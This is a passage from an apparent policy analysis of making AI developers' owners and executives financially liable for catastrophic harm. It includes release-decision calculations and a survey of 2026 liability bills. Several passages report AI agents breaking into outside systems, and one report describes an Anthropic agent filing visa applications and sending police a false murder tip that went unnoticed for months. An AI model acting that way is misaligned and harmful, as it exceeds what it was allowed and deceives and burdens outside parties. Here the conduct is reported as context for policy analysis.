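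The best case for making Anthropic's shareholders liable therefore rests on Amazon and Google, even though they hardly vote. Both sell Anthropic the computing power it runs on. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A shareholder with that power could also set safety conditions, and a possible bill of $35 billion would give it a reason to do so.

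Google also competes with Anthropic, so it might use a safety condition to slow Anthropic's releases, or learn trade secrets while checking compliance. An independent evaluator could reduce this danger by checking compliance for both companies.

### SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. In the months before the listing, it granted Elon Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards that depend on the company's market value. One award also requires a colony on Mars, and the other also requires data centers in space. Gerut estimates that the awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion if Musk meets every goal.

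Rule 10D-1 treats pay based on the share price as incentive-based, so it should cover both awards. The awards are not exempt, because Musk would meet the targets after the listing. If false accounts had pushed SpaceX's value past a milestone, the company might have to recover shares worth many billions of dollars, while the same error at Anthropic might cost its founders nothing.

Anthropic's awards are not necessarily worse for safety, since Musk's enormous gains from a higher market value may give him more reason to rush a product out. But boards can easily avoid clawbacks under Rule 10D-1 by rewarding executives for staying instead of for results. Double liability would be stricter for Musk than for Anthropic's founders, because the shares that give him control also carry economic rights.

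Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years, and their chief executives are plainly covered. The heads of their AI laboratories may not be, because each company initially decides whether a division head counts as an executive officer. A British-style rule based on who votes on a release would be harder to avoid.

Unvested shares matter more than salaries at these companies too. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, received $10.9 million in 2025 by the usual measure, most of it for personal security. By a different SEC measure, which includes changes in the value of unvested stock, he received $213.9 million. A malus rule limited to cash bonuses would miss almost all of the larger amount.

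Double liability would rarely matter to Alphabet's or Meta's shareholders, because the companies would first use advertising income to pay for AI disasters. This helps victims, but it also means that a rule aimed at companies that cannot pay would fall mainly on specialised developers, even if an Alphabet model were just as dangerous.

### OpenAI and developers abroad

OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for a listing but had not decided on timing, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The listing was still only a possibility in late October, according to Kanchwala's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth*. Rule 10D-1 does not apply to OpenAI until it lists its shares.

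Malus and double liability do not depend on a company being publicly listed, so a law could apply both to OpenAI today. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company. If that is still true, double liability would cost him nothing, and malus would cost him only whatever deferred pay he has. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, so controller liability might fall on a charity.

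| Developer | Rule 10D-1 | British-style malus | Double liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Covers two founders, but probably little of their pay | Large for hired executives, small for founders | Misses the controlling share |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Covers Musk's market-value awards | Could cancel awards he has not yet earned | Reaches Musk through his own shares |
| Alphabet and Meta | May miss the heads of AI | Reaches whoever approves models | Rarely due, because other businesses pay first |
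| OpenAI | Does not apply before a listing | Depends on what deferred pay executives hold | Reaches investors, but perhaps not the chief executive |
| Mistral and DeepSeek | Does not apply | Needs French or Chinese law | Hard to collect from the United States |

France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek have no shares on an American exchange, so Rule 10D-1 does not reach them. The rule does cover foreign companies that list in New York, such as Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. But a Chinese court would be unlikely to help an American receiver collect from shareholders in Hangzhou.

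LoPucki would exclude from the American market any foreign owners who refuse to pay. This could work against a company that sells subscriptions to American customers. It is much weaker against one that publishes its models for anyone to download, because criminals can use those models in the United States even if the developer has never done business there.

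## Whether the exposure would change a decision to release a model

Holding owners liable or cancelling executives' pay makes a developer safer only if it changes what the developer does. Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a model that will probably be very profitable but could cause a catastrophe. How likely would the catastrophe have to be before the owners or managers preferred not to release the model?

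### A release that could gain $150 billion

The developer is worth $1.5 trillion. If it releases the model and nothing goes wrong, its value rises by 10 percent, or $150 billion. With probability p, the model instead causes $5 trillion of harm to outsiders and the developer fails, which leaves its shares worthless. If it holds the model back, its value stays the same.

Under limited liability, the owners gain $150 billion with probability 1 − p and lose $1,500 billion with probability p. Release pays them on average if

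(1 − p) × 150 > p × 1,500

This rearranges to p < 150 ÷ 1,650, or 9.1 percent. In general, someone who gains G from a safe release and loses L in a disaster does better by releasing if

p < G ÷ (G + L)

The table applies this formula to several liability rules. The second row uses the roughly $259 billion that investors have paid into Anthropic.

| Whose loss counts | Loss in a disaster | Release pays if p is below |
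|---|---|---|
| Owners, limited liability | $1.5 trillion | 9.1 percent |
| Owners, double liability on money paid in | $1.76 trillion | 7.9 percent |
| Owners, double liability on market value | $3 trillion | 4.8 percent |
| Owners, pro rata liability paid in full | $6.5 trillion | 2.3 percent |
| Society | $6.5 trillion | 2.3 percent |

Society loses the developer's value as well as the $5 trillion, because most of that value comes from future profits that would vanish when the developer failed. If victims could somehow collect the full $1.5 trillion, society's loss would be $5 trillion and its threshold would be 2.9 percent.

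Double liability on market value stops releases with a risk between 4.8 and 9.1 percent. It does not stop those between 2.3 and 4.8 percent, which are bad for society. At a risk of 4 percent, on average, the owners gain $24 billion and society loses $116 billion.

### A founder with 1 percent and an executive with a bonus

A founder who owns 1 percent of the developer has a stake of $15 billion and gains $1.5 billion from a safe release. If the board could also cancel $72 million of his pay after a disaster, his threshold would barely change, falling from 9.09 to 9.05 percent.

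Double liability should matter more to the founder, since it would add $15 billion to his loss. But he can pay only from what he owns outside the company. If that comes to $280 million, about what each Anthropic founder received from the share sale, his threshold falls only to 8.9 percent. It would fall to 4.8 percent only if he could pay the whole charge. A founder whose wealth is almost all in one company is judgment-proof in the same way as the company.

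Requiring founders to place shares with a trustee would not help in this example, because the shares become worthless when the developer fails. The requirement would matter if the developer survived the disaster.

Suppose a hired executive will receive a $5 million bonus for releasing the model and has $40 million of deferred pay. If a disaster would cost her both, she gains on average from the release only if p is below 5 ÷ 45, or 11 percent. Insurance covering 90 percent of the deferred pay would cut her loss of that pay to $4 million and raise the threshold to 5 ÷ 9, or 56 percent. Britain's ban on such insurance would keep her threshold at 11 percent.

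Malus accounts for the whole deterrent here only if the deferred pay would otherwise survive the developer's failure, for example as cash in a separate trust. If the pay is held in the developer's shares, the failure wipes it out anyway.

Malus adds more to an executive's exposure when the developer survives the loss. A $5 billion loss would reduce the value of a $1.5 trillion developer by a third of 1 percent. An executive with $40 million of shares would lose only about $133,000, which is trivial compared with her bonus. Under malus, she could lose all $40 million.

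The exposure could make the executive too cautious. She would refuse a release with a 12 percent chance of causing $5 billion of harm, although the expected harm is $600 million and the expected gain is more than $130 billion. Boards should therefore cut less pay after smaller harms. Otherwise, the rule will block good releases and still be too weak to deter the worst ones.

To bring her threshold down to society's 2.3 percent, her possible loss would have to be 43 times her gain. The developer could put $217 million of her pay at risk, or it could leave the amount at risk at $40 million and cut her release bonus to about $920,000, which would be far cheaper. But if the $40 million is in shares, a safe release also raises their value by $4 million, so cutting the bonus would not be enough by itself.

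### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that the developer's owners receive all the benefits of the model. If users gained another $150 billion from a safe release, society's threshold would rise to 4.4 percent. Double liability would then be about right, and full pro rata liability would be too strict.

It also treats release as a yes-or-no decision, although a developer can usually test for longer. Suppose the risk is 2 percent, below every threshold in the first table, and more testing would halve it but let competitors take a fifth of the gain.

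| Expected gain | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, limited liability | $117 billion | $104 billion |
| Owners, double liability on market value | $87 billion | $89 billion |
| Society | $17 billion | $54 billion |

Under limited liability the owners skip the tests, and under double liability they narrowly prefer to run them. Exposure may therefore affect how carefully a developer prepares a model more than whether it releases one.

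Competition, by contrast, raises the owners' threshold. If holding the model back would cost the developer 10 percent of its value because a rival would take its customers, the threshold doubles to 18 percent under limited liability and 9.5 percent under double liability. Elon Musk has described this pressure, saying that he had held back on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that others would build them whether or not he did (quoted in Friedman, 2025, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*).

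People also care about things other than money. A founder may hold back a model because he doesn't want to kill anyone, or release it because he thinks a rival would do worse. Investors who own shares in many companies should be more cautious than the table suggests, because a $5 trillion disaster would hurt their other holdings.

Finally, the thresholds are not safe levels of risk. A developer that made ten releases, each with a 2 percent chance of disaster, would have an 18 percent chance of causing at least one.

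### Executives who think the risk is negligible

An executive who believes the risk is close to zero will release the model under any of these rules. The executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman, for example, apparently did not see the collapse coming. Double liability changes the owners' decision only if they put the risk between 4.8 and 9.1 percent, and most people would already hesitate to release a model they thought had a 5 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm.

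AI executives do not generally call the danger negligible. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5 percent, and puts Dario Amodei's estimate at 10 to 25 percent. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, cites an Axios report that top AI executives and researchers privately think a major incident is inevitable. But these estimates concern AI as a whole, so an executive can hold them and still believe that his own company's next model is safe.

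Exposure gives people who think the risk is low a reason to check. In the testing example, double liability made the tests worth their cost even though the owners thought the risk was low. Large shareholders who could owe billions might also ask for an independent evaluation. But penalties can correct an honest mistake about the risk only if testing can find the danger.

### Harm too large for anyone to pay

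If the possible harm rises from $5 trillion to $50 trillion, society's threshold falls from 2.3 to 0.3 percent, but the owners' threshold under double liability stays at 4.8 percent because they cannot lose more. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to collect from the owners.

The best answer is to impose financial penalties for near misses as well. Weil's proposal for extra damages would do this for companies, and British banks can already cut pay for a risk management failure that caused no loss. Suppose that a near miss is ten times as likely as the catastrophe, and that the executive with $40 million of deferred pay would lose it, along with her bonus, after either. The probability of catastrophe that would deter her from releasing the model then falls from 11 percent to 1 percent.

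The 2026 incidents in which agents broke into outside systems suggest that at least some dangers produce warnings first, though a model that helped someone build a biological weapon might give no warning. For this approach to work, executives also have to lose money over near misses, even when the developer can easily pay for the damage. Malus therefore suits it better than double liability, which applies only after a company has failed.

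### Delay and disputed causation

Suppose criminals use three companies' models to plan an attack. Each company can argue that the criminals relied mainly on the other two, or would have managed without any of them. Courts could take years to decide, while the executive's pay keeps vesting. If she expects a 50 percent chance that anyone will hold her responsible in time, her threshold doubles from 11 to 22 percent.

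Developers may not know what their systems have done. Kahn describes an Anthropic agent that tried to fill in American visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither action had much effect, and Anthropic seems to have discovered them only months later, while going back through its records.

Malus can avoid much of the dispute about causation. A board could cancel an executive's deferred pay for releasing a model that had failed a required safety test, without proving that the model caused a particular attack. The developer would have to set its tests in advance and record who approved each release. Shareholder liability cannot avoid the dispute this way, because somebody must first establish how much the company owes and that it cannot pay.

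### Executives who leave for rivals

An executive who dislikes malus can join a developer that doesn't apply it. Chief executives left British banks after the 2010 pay code, which suggests that some AI executives would move too.

If every American developer had to follow the same rule, an executive would gain little by moving between them. Britain lets a banker's old employer have replacement awards reduced, and a version of that rule for AI developers could also stop an executive from escaping the consequences of an earlier release by changing jobs.

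An executive could avoid the exposure by moving abroad or founding a small company that the law exempts. A rule that covered only the largest developers might therefore push some dangerous work into companies with less money to pay victims. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by basing coverage on how capable a company's models are rather than on its headcount or revenue.

### A reason to hide incidents

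Penalties for near misses give executives a reason to hide them. Suppose an executive will lose $40 million if an incident becomes known, and she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that someone will find out if she doesn't report it. Her expected loss from hiding it is $12 million, so she hides it. If a prompt report reduced her loss to $10 million, she would do better by reporting.

Concealment is a real danger, as Edison managers showed when they hid injuries to win bonuses. The Anthropic incidents are not clear evidence of it, since the company apparently did not know about them earlier. Still, governments learned of them only months after they happened. Kahn reports that the White House then ordered Anthropic and other leading developers to disclose any known incidents immediately.

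A permanent duty to report incidents would help. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that American law did not require developers to report hacks of their most advanced models, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Senator Mark Warner's bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would require testing before release but make incident reporting voluntary (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

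The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would go further by letting the Department of Homeland Security order developers to report incidents and to shut down or slow dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. A $20 million penalty would matter little to a developer worth $1.5 trillion, but an executive who stood to lose that much of her own pay for hiding an incident would take it far more seriously.

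### OpenAI's exit agreements

Recovery terms can also silence the people most likely to warn the public. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake they had already earned in the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. The company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

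The threat could work without OpenAI taking anyone's equity, because an employee with most of her savings in the company would have had a strong reason to sign and stay quiet. Kokotajlo later testified at the same Senate hearing as Ohm and urged the government to slow the race to automate AI research. If he had signed, he might have said less in public.

A law that let developers take back pay on safety grounds could give them a similar threat with better legal support. Reformers have proposed that other companies take back pay for conduct that causes serious reputational harm, and that trigger would be especially dangerous here. A researcher who tells a newspaper that a model is unsafe may well harm her employer's reputation, and the board could claim that her disclosure justified cancelling her shares.

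Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the rule only to people who approve releases and executives responsible for safety. They could also list the triggers in the law, void any term that makes earned pay depend on silence, and let an employee appeal to someone outside the company. These limits would weaken deterrence only a little, because most researchers don't decide whether to release a model.

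### Bills in Congress

The White House wants lawsuits, instead of new rules, to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that existing law covers agents that act without instructions, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. That would be difficult to prove against OpenAI or Anthropic, because nobody at either company told an agent to break into anything.

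Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson he would not rely on current law for these cases. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, thinks a developer can no longer claim ignorance once its agents have done this several times. That seems right by common sense, but a criminal court might want evidence about the particular agent and the people who ran it.

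By October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act to change this (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would amend the hacking law. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators, who put agents to work, would be liable if they knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Federal and state prosecutors could bring cases.

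Murphy said that executives could go to jail, according to 葉. In the published summaries, liability falls on "operators and developers", which would usually mean companies, so prosecutors might still have to show what a particular executive did or knew. If they could, the threat would be strong, because no company or insurer can serve an executive's prison sentence. Suppose the executive with $40 million of deferred pay was certain to go to prison after a disaster and would pay $177 million to avoid prison. Her threshold would fall from 11 percent to 2.3 percent, the same as society's.

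The bill faces resistance from Hawley's own party. At his hearing, most of the other Republicans stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding".

On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that the developers' agents cause (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

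Making lawsuits easier for victims to win could matter as much as double liability. The first calculation assumed that a disaster always ruins the developer. If victims had only an even chance of winning in court, and the developer otherwise lost nothing, the owners' threshold under limited liability would be 18 percent. A law that made victims certain to win would reduce it to 9.1 percent, but no further, because the owners would still lose only what they had invested.

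Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, announced a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks on the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The framework would bind nobody until lawmakers turned it into a bill and passed it.

### Proposals from outside Congress

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a stricter law for legislators to adopt. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers of the most powerful models pay for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful. An event would count as catastrophic if it killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion of property damage. When several developers contributed to a model, victims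 could collect the full amount from any of them.

Developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. Victims could sue for up to six years after discovering their injuries. British banks must defer bonuses for four years, which is shorter than either period.

The model bill would void contracts that force other businesses to indemnify a developer. A companion bill on product liability has a similar clause for contracts that shift a developer's liability onto others, according to Future of Life Institute (2026). Neither clause would stop a developer from indemnifying its own executives. Anthony Aguirre, an institute co-founder, has called for executives to be personally liable as well, but the model bill places liability only on companies.

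Kahn warns that strict liability could discourage developers from publishing their models and push them into their customers' industries. A developer that must pay for every catastrophe its model causes may prefer to run hospital software itself, for example, rather than trust a customer to use the model safely.

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair supplement company Nutrafol and has invested in Anthropic and xAI, calls for penalties for individuals in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026). He would punish leaders who knowingly release systems that pose serious risks, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish them for every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

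He argues from experience that managers learn what to test from a safety checklist, whereas personal liability makes them worry about what the list omits. One founder's account is weak evidence, but his reasoning fits the difference between safety targets and recovery after a disaster under California's wildfire law. His proposal would also spare investors like himself, because only managers would be liable.

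Friedman would instead make the other leading developers pay for any harm beyond what the responsible developer could cover. Each would owe a share in proportion to its own risk, which a formula would estimate from figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. He takes the idea from state guaranty funds, in which insurers cover the unpaid claims of a failed insurer.

In the hypothetical case, a rival with a fifth of the industry's liability would owe $1 trillion after a disaster. If the risk were 3 percent, that rival would expect to lose $30 billion from another developer's release, so it would have good reason to demand more testing. Friedman hopes developers would agree on common safety practices and share tools for controlling AI systems. He suggests an exemption from competition law to allow such agreements.

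The releasing developer's owners would still lose only their $1.5 trillion, so their threshold would stay at 9.1 percent unless rivals could influence the decision. Friedman would make the developer use up its own money first, which keeps it from passing costs to its rivals too early. But he suggests exceptions for a developer worth keeping in business, which would weaken its incentive to be careful. A disaster on this scale might also ruin the rivals before they could pay.

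| Proposal | Who would be liable | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators; executives could face jail, according to Murphy | Introduced in the Senate |
| Trahan's CLAIM Act | Developers | Discussion draft |
| Cantwell's framework | No charge on executives or owners in the published summary | Framework, not a bill |
| The institute's model bill | Developers, even if they were careful | Available for legislators to adopt |
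| Aguirre's call | Executives personally | Public argument |
| Tsetis's proposal | Leaders who knowingly take or hide serious risks | Opinion article |
| Friedman's shared liability | Other leading developers | Academic proposal |

None of the bills, drafts or frameworks in the table, as published or summarised, provides for clawbacks, makes shareholders liable for more than they invested or bars companies from indemnifying their executives. LoPucki's plan for controlling owners comes closer to making the people who decide on a release pay, but it is also still a proposal. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in January 2027.
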